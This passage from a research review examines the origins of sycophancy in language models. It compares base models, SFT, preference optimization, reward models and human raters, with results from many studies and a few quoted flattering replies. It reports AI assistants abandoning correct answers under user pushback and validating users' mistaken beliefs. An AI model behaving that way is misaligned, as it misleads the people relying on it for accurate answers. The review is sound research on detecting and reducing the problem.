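| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

Qwen2.5 is the exception. Its pretraining text is known to include material written by assistants, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the difference, though they couldn't test this. In OLMo-2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

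Three other results point the other way. De Marez and colleagues found that, on the same items, base models flipped 23.3% of the time and assistants 16.3%. The assistant was more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and all but one of the exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. The average advantage may not hold in general, because it depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Yao and colleagues also found that assistants flipped less than their base models when the claim came before the question.

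Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested pressure from other AI models instead of a user. They told models that several peers agreed on a wrong answer, and compared base models with assistants in 12 combinations of model family and type of pressure. In ten of them, the base model gave up correct answers at least as often as the assistant.

Yao and colleagues say their measurements reconcile their findings with Gupta and colleagues' result because flip rates and pushes capture different things. That explains how a model can be moved without flipping, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, because the two teams' flip rates also point in opposite directions. Both teams tested Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 at nearly the same sizes. The wider range of cues can't explain the difference either. Llama's base model flipped only 11 times across all the cues, so it must have resisted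 the users' suggestions too.

The format of the prompts might matter. Yao and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural continuation. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter inside a chat-style message and then measured the probability of each letter. A base model that was unlikely to continue with a letter might still rate the same letter most likely whatever the message contained, and so appear hard to influence. This is only a possibility, since no one has yet run both sets of prompts on the same base models and compared the results question by question.

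The activity inside the base models fits a middle position, in which they seem to register a user's suggestion even in a test where they rarely act on it. Gupta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a base model's internal activity, which answers the matching assistant would change. The classifier scored 0.70 when the prompt contained a user's suggestion and 0.54 when the suggestion was removed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other cues raised the score by only 0.03 on average.

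These studies support the view that pretraining creates some deference. Two found that base models often change their answers, and a third measured the push toward deference directly. The studies don't establish whether an assistant typically changes its answer more or less often than the base model it came from.

### Capitulation in conversation

Base models behave differently when the objection comes after they have answered. Yao and colleagues tested whether models gave in when asked only "Are you sure?" They grouped the questions by how firmly the model had held its answer, so that firmness would not be mistaken for resistance to sycophancy.

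On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the base models gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers at any level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5's base model on its less firm answers. Assistants gave up more than half of their least firm correct answers, and Llama-3.1's assistant gave up nearly all of them. Even among their firmest answers, the released assistants gave up between 6% and 52%.

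The difference appears before preference optimization. Tülu-3 capitulated most often immediately after SFT, and DPO then reduced capitulation. In OLMo-2, capitulation grew at each stage. The early appearance fits Yang and colleagues' account, but Camila Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Yao and colleagues cite, find that capitulation grows mainly at the preference stage.

Assistants switch answers much more often when the user names an alternative. When the user's second message was "I think the answer is B", assistants switched on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question flipped only 12–52%. Several assistants switched almost as often on firm answers as on weak ones, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception and kept most of its firmest answers.

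Some base models also changed their answers when the objection named an alternative. Llama-3.1's base model switched answers on about half of the questions, regardless of how firmly it had held them, while Mistral's kept the answers it had held firmly. The claim that capitulation comes from post-training is therefore well supported only for objections that name no alternative. Even for those, the evidence comes from only three base models, because OLMo-2's stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The base models also changed their answers more often on a question set with only two options, where rejecting one answer implies the other.

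*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) more likely tested trained assistants than base models, although Yao and colleagues describe its two models as base models. When challenged with the same kind of bare objection, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B dropped 40.7% and 51.7% of their correct answers. In the paper's tables, "base" means a model without the experimental intervention, and the sample replies contain phrases typical of a trained assistant, such as "You're right to question me!" The result therefore does little to weaken the finding that base models mostly resist such objections.

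Giving way sometimes corrects a mistake. Across all the questions, the objection made Gemma replace a correct answer with a wrong one 21% of the time and a wrong answer with a correct one 11% of the time. Genadi and colleagues also reduced the harmful changes by adjusting a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads gave particular weight to the user's expression of doubt. The adjustment lowered Llama's rate of capitulation from 51.7% to 25.0% and Gemma's from 40.7% to 34.4%.

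### A sycophantic character in pretraining

Pretraining can also teach a model what a sycophant is like without making the model behave as one. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for this knowledge in checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. At each checkpoint, they described a character with a certain trait and one with the opposite trait, and had the model write what each would do. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of texts is the trait's "persona vector". Adding this vector to the model's activity as it writes should strengthen the trait.

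A working vector for sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may have existed earlier, but the model could not yet write well enough for the method to find it. The vector kept changing as pretraining continued, but even early versions made the finished assistant more sycophantic. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found much the same in Apertus, a model with different training data, although its earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

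They conclude that persona representations originate in pretraining and that later training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. This shows that post-training can draw on an existing representation of sycophancy, but not that the base model is sycophantic by default. The same method finds a vector for an evil character early in pretraining, and being able to portray a villain doesn't make a model malicious. A model has to represent flatterers to predict novels, letters and online arguments that contain them.

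The finding is therefore compatible with both Yao and colleagues' claim that deference begins in pretraining and Gupta and colleagues' claim that base models rarely act on it. It may also explain why capitulation can emerge so quickly during SFT. The examples might only need to make a familiar kind of character more likely, rather than teach a new behavior.

### Which forms need no user base

Yao and colleagues' distinction explains part of the older disagreement. Perez, Wei and their colleagues put an opinion in the prompt, as in a test of deference, and found agreement in base models. Researchers who blamed later training often challenged an assistant after it had answered. Both groups could be right about the behavior they measured. The distinction does not explain why OpenAI's base models were so much worse than Anthropic's models at matching users' opinions on the same questions. Yao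 and colleagues also did not test opinions, and deference on exam questions may work differently from agreement about politics.

Some base models defer to a claim in the prompt before anyone has rated their replies, and the results from PaLM make it unlikely that imitation of ChatGPT is the whole cause. Users' tastes might still affect how strongly the final product defers.

SFT checkpoints already give in when a user objects without giving a reason, before the product is released, so this behavior doesn't need feedback from the product's own users either. This conclusion is weaker than the one about deference, because SFT examples can come from older chatbots and the behavior could reflect what those chatbots' users liked.

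There is little evidence about social sycophancy in base models. The tests used multiple-choice questions, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues' conversations lasted only two turns. Nobody asked the base models whether a plan was wise or whether the user had treated a friend badly. Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closest to testing social sycophancy when they classified what the sycophantic Alex did. He rarely offered emotional validation, but this may reflect the situations they put him in. Long conversations and models that reason before answering could also produce different results.

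Further training can reduce the deference a product inherits from its base model, so where deference persists, the developer may have chosen not to remove it. Wei and colleagues reduced agreement with users' opinions by 4.7–10.0% by training Flan-PaLM on simple claims whose truth had no connection to what the user believed. Training the smallest model took about 20 minutes on 64 specialized chips. The larger models also stopped accepting false sums, but the smallest began to accept all of them.

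The base model also can't explain every difference between assistants. The Llama-3.1 and Tülu-3 assistants come from the same base model, yet they abandon their answers at different rates when a user objects. Later training must cause this difference, but Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of it does.

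## Which training stage and which data add sycophancy

Companies rarely release copies of a commercial chatbot from partway through its training, so to find out which stage adds sycophancy, researchers rely on open models with a public checkpoint for every stage. Yang and colleagues tested three such families: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), from the company Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama-3.1 base model.

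### Scores at each stage

The researchers ran three tests on every checkpoint. In the rebuttal test, a user argues for a wrong answer to a math or medical question, and the score is the share of rebuttals that make the model change a right answer to a wrong one. The opinion test reuses questions from Perez and colleagues, on which a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The social test uses advice requests collected by Cheng and colleagues, and its score combines how often replies offer emotional validation, avoid direct guidance and accept the user's framing.

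| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
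| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model already has at least 92% of the preference-optimized model's score. Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

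The largest rise after SFT was in OLMo 3's last stage, when its opinion score increased by 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues describe this stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. If all the rewards were of that kind, they did not reflect anyone's preference for agreement. The corresponding stage added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3's score, but that score was already 92%.

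The social results suggest that SFT makes models more comforting, but that they already tend to accept the user's account of events before SFT. When asked for advice, base models offered emotional validation in 37–47% of their coherent replies. After SFT the figure was 65–84%, compared with 19% for human replies. But more than 90% of the base models' coherent replies already accepted the user's framing. The base figures are uncertain because fewer than half of the base models' replies were coherent enough to count.

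A model's average score can stay stable while its behavior changes. One part of the social test uses Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference optimization raised OLMo 3's rate of emotional validation from 74% to 88% and its avoidance of direct guidance from 66% to 84%, but lowered its acceptance of the poster's framing from 88% to 71%. The headline score, which includes only the first of these three measures, rose by 4 points.

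Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar problem in a much larger sample of 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the assistant had given it, then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict after a user's contrary opinion than after an irrelevant remark. The average difference typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the final one.

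The questions on which a model gave in changed far more. Huang and Cai calculated how well earlier checkpoints predict these questions, after allowing for verdicts that change without pressure. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction), base models scored at most 0.15 for six released assistants in the OLMo 3 and Llama-3.1 families. The assistants' own preference-optimized checkpoints scored 0.85–0.98, and SFT checkpoints in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families scored 0.39–0.89. Preference optimization can therefore greatly change which questions a model gives in on, even if it hardly changes how often the model gives in.

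A stage's name can also be a poor guide to the data used in it. OLMo 3's developers added instruction-style examples during mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses more selective data. Just before this, a user's contrary opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. After 2,000 steps on the new data, the effect was 59 points. In Apertus, the effect grew from 10 points to 27 during SFT. Both cases suggest that examples of an assistant following instructions make a model more compliant, whichever stage contains them. However, a third model, K2-Horizon, already gave in at its earliest public checkpoint. Several features of training also change at once between checkpoints, so Huang and Cai do not claim to have isolated a cause.

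### Why the base models gave in to rebuttals

Base models gave up 59–78% of their right answers in Yang and colleagues' tests but mostly kept them after a bare objection in Yao and colleagues' tests. Both studies included Llama-3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model, so the difference must come largely from the tests.

Every rebuttal in the newer study names a wrong answer. In the mildest, the user says only that the answer should be that one instead. Others add a claim of expertise, an invented argument, or an invented research paper with an abstract. This is much stronger pressure than "Are you sure?" When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, Llama-3.1's base model switched about half the time, close to its 59% switching rate in the rebuttal test.

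Half of the rebuttals also come before the question, in a new conversation, as a note stating the answer. The score therefore mixes deferring to a stated answer with giving in to pushback.

The studies also measured answers differently. Yao and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, while Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model grade the text. A weak model may solve a problem once, then get it wrong after any change to the conversation. The rebuttal test has no neutral follow-up to measure this instability, which can be large. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3, at the end of its first pretraining stage, dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after an irrelevant remark.

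The base models' prompt may also have encouraged them to change their answers, because it ended with "Revised Answer:" after the rebuttal. The assistants received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message. The fall in rebuttal scores from base model to SFT is therefore weak evidence that SFT reduces sycophancy. Comparisons among the later checkpoints are more reliable, since those models all received chat messages.

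### Scoring data along a "sycophancy direction"

To look for the data responsible, Yang and colleagues turned to the models' internal activity. They took 450 of the opinion questions and ran each final model twice on every question, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference in activity between the two answers is the sycophancy direction, which resembles the persona vector of Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The agreeing answer was A for half of the questions and B for the rest, so that the direction would not simply represent a letter. Next, they ran the model on samples of its own training data and gave each example a score:

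score = (activity on this example − average activity on all examples) · direction.

The dot product measures how far the example's activity lies along the direction, which has a length of 1. A positive score means the example lies further towards the agreeing side than the average training example.

SFT and preference data had similar average scores. The two were equal in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, counting repeats, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT sets. Yang and colleagues infer that models may get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

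The preference data had their own bias. In all three families, the chosen replies scored 0.020–0.025 higher on average than the rejected ones. Preference optimization trains on this difference, so counting examples is a poor way to compare its effect with that of SFT.

Some evidence suggests that the direction affects behavior. Adding it to the models' activity raised a judge's sycophancy ratings from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. Random directions had little effect. For OLMo 3, the rating rose only from 27 to 28, although adding the direction at a different layer raised it to about 35.

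High-scoring data don't necessarily make a model sycophantic. The top dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of math word problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle. SmolLM3's top dataset contains summaries of friendly emails. Neither kind of example requires the assistant to agree with a mistaken user. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often contain named people and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly detect a cheerful style. Strong steering also made the models answer "Agree" when matching the user's view meant answering "Disagree".

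The ranking of datasets can also depend on the checkpoint. Rankings based on directions from the base and final models correlated at 0.91 for OLMo 3 but only 0.18 for Tülu 3. The researchers did not retrain any model without its high-scoring datasets, which would have directly tested whether those datasets cause sycophancy.

### Preference data with no visible sycophancy

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the data and retrained the models. Their main test used 1,000 exam questions that every model answered correctly at first, followed by 11 objections that named no alternative answer. OLMo 3 gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO, while Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%.

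When the objection named a wrong answer, OLMo 3's SFT model already switched its answer 97.5% of the time, and DPO did not raise that rate. This helps explain why Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals always name an answer, saw so little effect from the same training.

For about half of the pairs in OLMo 3's preference data, the developers always treated a reply from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose between replies from a pool of open models. Training on the first group alone raised capitulation to 38.1%, and training on the GPT-judged group alone raised it to 21.1%.

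Blank and colleagues explain the first result through the reward that DPO implies when one model writes all the chosen replies and another writes all the rejected ones:

reward = ln(probability under the chosen model / probability under the rejected model).

DPO can amplify the difference between two models when the one that wrote the chosen replies gives in more readily than the one that wrote the rejected replies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen replies, gave in 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B gave in 0.6% of the time. The student model trained on their replies gave in more often than either. If the two models are equally likely to give in, giving in earns no extra reward, however often they do it.

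The researchers trained 15 students on different pairs of models. All the students started from the SFT model's capitulation rate of 12.5%. The logarithm of the ratio between the capitulation rates of the two models in a pair explained 76% of the variation among the students. Seven of the pairs show this relationship and its limits.

| Chosen model (its own rate) | Rejected model (its own rate) | Student's rate |
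|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The Llama pair fits the explanation well. Its chosen and rejected models both gave in often, and the student hardly changed. In most pairs, however, the more sycophantic model is also larger and more capable, so the student could be learning some other difference between them. The OLMo 2 models help separate these possibilities because the smaller one gives in more. Choosing the smaller model's replies produced the more sycophantic student, as the explanation predicts. The last two rows don't fit the explanation. Qwen3-14B gives in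 slightly less than Qwen3-4B, but choosing the 14B model's replies nearly doubled the rate at which the student gave in. Some of the effect may therefore come from other differences between how larger and smaller models write.

The replies contained little open sycophancy. A judge model found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Anyone forecasting from visible agreement would have predicted less sycophancy rather than more. Removing up to 60,000 examples that appeared to encode sycophancy did not reduce it.

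Training the model to imitate the chosen replies (SFT) raised capitulation less than training it to contrast good and bad replies. SFT raised it to 21.3%, an increase less than half of DPO's, while six other contrastive methods raised it to between 32% and 45%.

The clearest causal test used Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues kept its SFT model and preference prompts but replaced the replies with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. After DPO, the new model gave in 27.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the official version. The test can't separate the effect of the replies from that of the method of choosing between them, because both changed, but developers decide both.

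### Inheritance from chatbots that people have rated

These findings do not rule out user demand as a source of sycophancy. Commercial chatbots wrote much of the SFT data for the three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, so the tastes of those chatbots' users may have reached the open models indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training on a stronger model's outputs as a common part of post-training and notes that a laboratory may keep a large unreleased model for this purpose.

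Besides imitating flattering examples, a model can pick up a trait from text that doesn't display it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal.

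Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student models derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). A commercial chatbot and an open model trained on its replies usually don't, so hidden traces in those replies may matter less than imitation. The contrast effect can cross model families, since replies from Qwen models made both OLMo and Llama students more sycophantic.

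Testing models trained without chatbot-written examples would show how much sycophancy SFT adds by itself. The closest case is the rise in agreement that Wei and colleagues found in Flan-PaLM. That model came out shortly before ChatGPT, so user preferences passed on through chatbot-written examples are an unlikely cause. But the result covers only opinions, so it doesn't show whether human-written examples would also produce the emotional validation that appears after SFT in newer models.

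Huang and Cai also examined versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. On the prediction scale described above, this time across all 13 kinds of pressure, the base model scored 0.33–0.94 for these versions and below 0.1 for the two assistants that had also been through SFT and DPO. The SFT examples and DPO preference pairs evidently replaced much of the base model's pattern. However, chatbots had already influenced this base model, because its mid-training data include reasoning written by Google's Gemini and other models.

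Scores along the sycophancy direction are weaker evidence. The OpenAssistant conversations, which volunteers wrote, scored lowest of Tülu 3's SFT sets, and human-written Reddit replies scored lower still. People may write less sycophantically than chatbots, or the measure may respond to chatbot style rather than sycophancy. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, is the SFT set most directly linked to a product's users. It scored slightly below the SFT average in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so it doesn't appear to be an unusually strong source of sycophancy.

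None of these studies varied how the older chatbot was trained. Blank and colleagues show that Qwen3-32B's replies can make another model more sycophantic, but not whether Qwen3-32B got this tendency from raters, users, older chatbots or its pretraining text.

### Developers' decisions and human preferences

Yang and colleagues infer that developers' decisions about training data may contribute more to sycophancy than human preferences do. The evidence that those decisions matter is strong. In the Tülu 3 experiment, changing the source of replies almost quadrupled capitulation, even though human preferences stayed the same.

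The comparison with human preferences is much less secure, because it assumes those preferences enter during preference optimization. OLMo 3's preference data came almost entirely from models, so the rise in capitulation at that stage isn't direct evidence of what people like. SFT data can also carry the preferences of people who rated the chatbot that wrote it. A developer may choose that chatbot because people like it, which makes the choice itself a response to demand. Scores for each stage therefore can't show how much responsibility belongs to developers and how much to the public.

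The results are evidence against one version of the user-demand explanation, which is that a chatbot becomes this sycophantic only by attracting and learning from users who want approval. The published training data for these three families consist of examples, preference pairs and prompts, with no stage that learns from the models' own users, yet the models became sycophantic. Feedback from approval-seeking users could still make them more so. The tastes of another company's users may also have contributed, but no one has measured how much.

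## What paid raters and reward models favor

People's ratings can show what they reward, unlike scores for each training stage. Many of these ratings come from paid workers, whose situation differs from that of product users.

### The rater's position

Companies publish little about their current raters, but research datasets give an idea of the work. For HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) compared two replies and chose the one they would find more helpful if they had written the request. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues hired fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Workers needed an approval rating of at least 99% and had to pass Prolific's test for AI tasks. Each read a question and two replies, chose one reply or declared a tie, and briefly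 explained the choice. Workers earned $1 for about four minutes of work.

A rater often judges a reply to someone else's question and never has to act on the advice. This could make sycophancy less appealing, because a reply that agrees with a stranger doesn't flatter the rater. It could also make sycophancy harder to spot. If a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, for example, the rater has only the user's account of what the friend said, while the user was there. A rater who can't check a claim may go by how convincing the reply sounds.

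Quick judgments are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favored the same reply 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. Random inconsistency doesn't create a preference for replies that agree with the user, since it pushes choices towards an even split. A bias that raters share is more serious. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't remove the bias.

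### The case against human ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the best-known argument that human ratings contribute to sycophancy. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, repeated users' mistakes and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

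To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature sways raters. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices left out of its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

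With everything else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful replies.

The feature for matching the user covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which reply better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. Giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who asked for one would count, and so would agreeing with a user who is right. The regression therefore shows that raters like replies that match the user, but not how much of this is sycophancy.

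### Persuasive replies to false beliefs

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated them to be true. One of the hardest was that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation and a sycophantic reply that argued for the user's mistaken belief. To make the sycophantic reply persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to pick the best.

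The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it favors agreement, because the bare correction was a short reply written by a person, while the sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

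Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic reply with the explained correction. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They hadn't stated the false beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes are better evidence that a persuasive falsehood can fool people than that people enjoy flattery. Using better-informed raters would reduce such mistakes, but those raters might like flattery just as much.

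### Mixed effects of optimization

Claude 2's reward model did not favor every form of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and used the reward model to choose the best. As the number of replies grew, giving the reward model more influence over the result, the chosen replies became less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

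During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, by contrast, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem and to match its feedback on a text to the user's feelings about it. In an older model with 52 billion parameters, reinforcement learning increased biased feedback and biased answers but had no clear effect on the poem test. The effect of a reward model thus depends on its preferences, the prompts and the optimization method.

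The researchers also inserted a short exchange before each prompt to the reward model, in which the user asked for a truthful reply and the assistant promised one. The reward model's choices then became consistently less sycophantic, so its usual choices evidently didn't come only from an inability to identify truthful replies.

In a harsher test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies that Claude 2's reward model selected were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would still have selected sycophantic ones about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful reply.

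Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too, and Yang and colleagues later found the same in open models. But Sharma and colleagues also noted that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training, and it remained. Human ratings can therefore contribute to sycophancy by failing to remove it, even if they didn't create it.

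### A smaller preference than the regression suggested

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by researchers at Meta, re-examined HH-RLHF in October 2026 along with two other datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website that compares chatbots. Community Alignment contains the choices people in five countries made among four replies. An AI grader identified the claims in each user's message, judged how well supported they were and scored each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). It also marked agreement as inappropriate when the claim called for correction.

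| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately | Only the other reply agreed inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The study concludes that people's preference for validating replies is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For example, when a user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Sharma and colleagues may therefore have partly measured a reasonable preference for replies that agree with users who are right.

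However, the overall differences are small partly because there are many ties. A reward model learns about agreement mainly from pairs in which one reply agrees more than the other. When only one of the replies agreed inappropriately, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers preferred it about 58% of the time and Arena's visitors about 55%, while the split in Community Alignment was almost even. By the formulas for preference optimization, even a preference as small as 58% is enough to change behavior substantially when β is low. These percentages don't adjust for other differences between the replies, so raters may have been choosing a clearer or more detailed reply that happened to agree.

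People also disliked unwarranted disagreement. When only one reply strongly challenged a valid claim, Arena's visitors chose the other about three times out of four, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did so about 59% of the time. Rejecting such replies is sensible, but a reward model could learn from these choices to score disagreement lower even when the user is wrong.

The exact figures depend on which AI grades the replies. With two other AI graders, people still preferred the more agreeable reply in all three datasets. But any two graders agreed only 71–78% of the time on whether a reply was inappropriately agreeable, so the smallest differences are in doubt.

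Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and tentative language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing or to suggest coping instead of changing the situation. This looks more like a preference for a gentle manner than for sycophantic advice. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the same measures for counting warmth as sycophancy. Deliberately cold replies written for the paper passed Cheng and colleagues' tests, but most failed a separate test for suitable validation.

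### Whether reward models exaggerate human taste

If a reward model scores flattering replies higher than people do, the excess is an artifact of training, however much raters or users like flattery. Researchers need human and reward-model judgments of the same replies to measure it.

To make this comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o answered each one, rewrote the answer to be more sycophantic, then rewrote it again to remove the sycophancy. Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. Comparing two rewrites reduces the chance that judges are reacting to the rewriting itself.

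People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while three commercial chatbots acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75–85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by around 10 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between people and the chatbots.

Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data did not show this excess. They chose the sycophantic reply about as often as people did, or less. They favored vague and jargon-filled replies much more than people did, so the method could detect when reward models exaggerated people's preferences.

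The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, only a little better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so the matching average doesn't mean that they had learned human judgment. A reward model can overrate flattery on some questions, underrate it on others, and still get the average right. Training could then reinforce flattery on the questions where it scores too high.

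The flattery was also rather crude. One sample rewrite begins, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the user's "insightful question". People who dislike such flattery might still favor subtler agreement. The questions also concerned opinions, so the result provides little evidence about whether reward models are too willing to endorse factual errors.

### How a reward model could come to favor false claims

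In tests of factual questions, reward models often favor answers that agree with a user's errors, but these tests lack a human comparison. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions that each could judge correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the correct one 24–63% of the time. People who saw the same suggestions might also have chosen some of the wrong answers, so these rates don't measure how much more often the models favor wrong answers than people do.

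Both the starting language model and the later training seem to affect how much a reward model defers to users. Three of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' study came from the same training pipeline, Skywork, but started from different language models. They sided with the wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Another reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, started from a Llama model of the same generation and size as the one used for the 31% Skywork model, but its rate was 58%.

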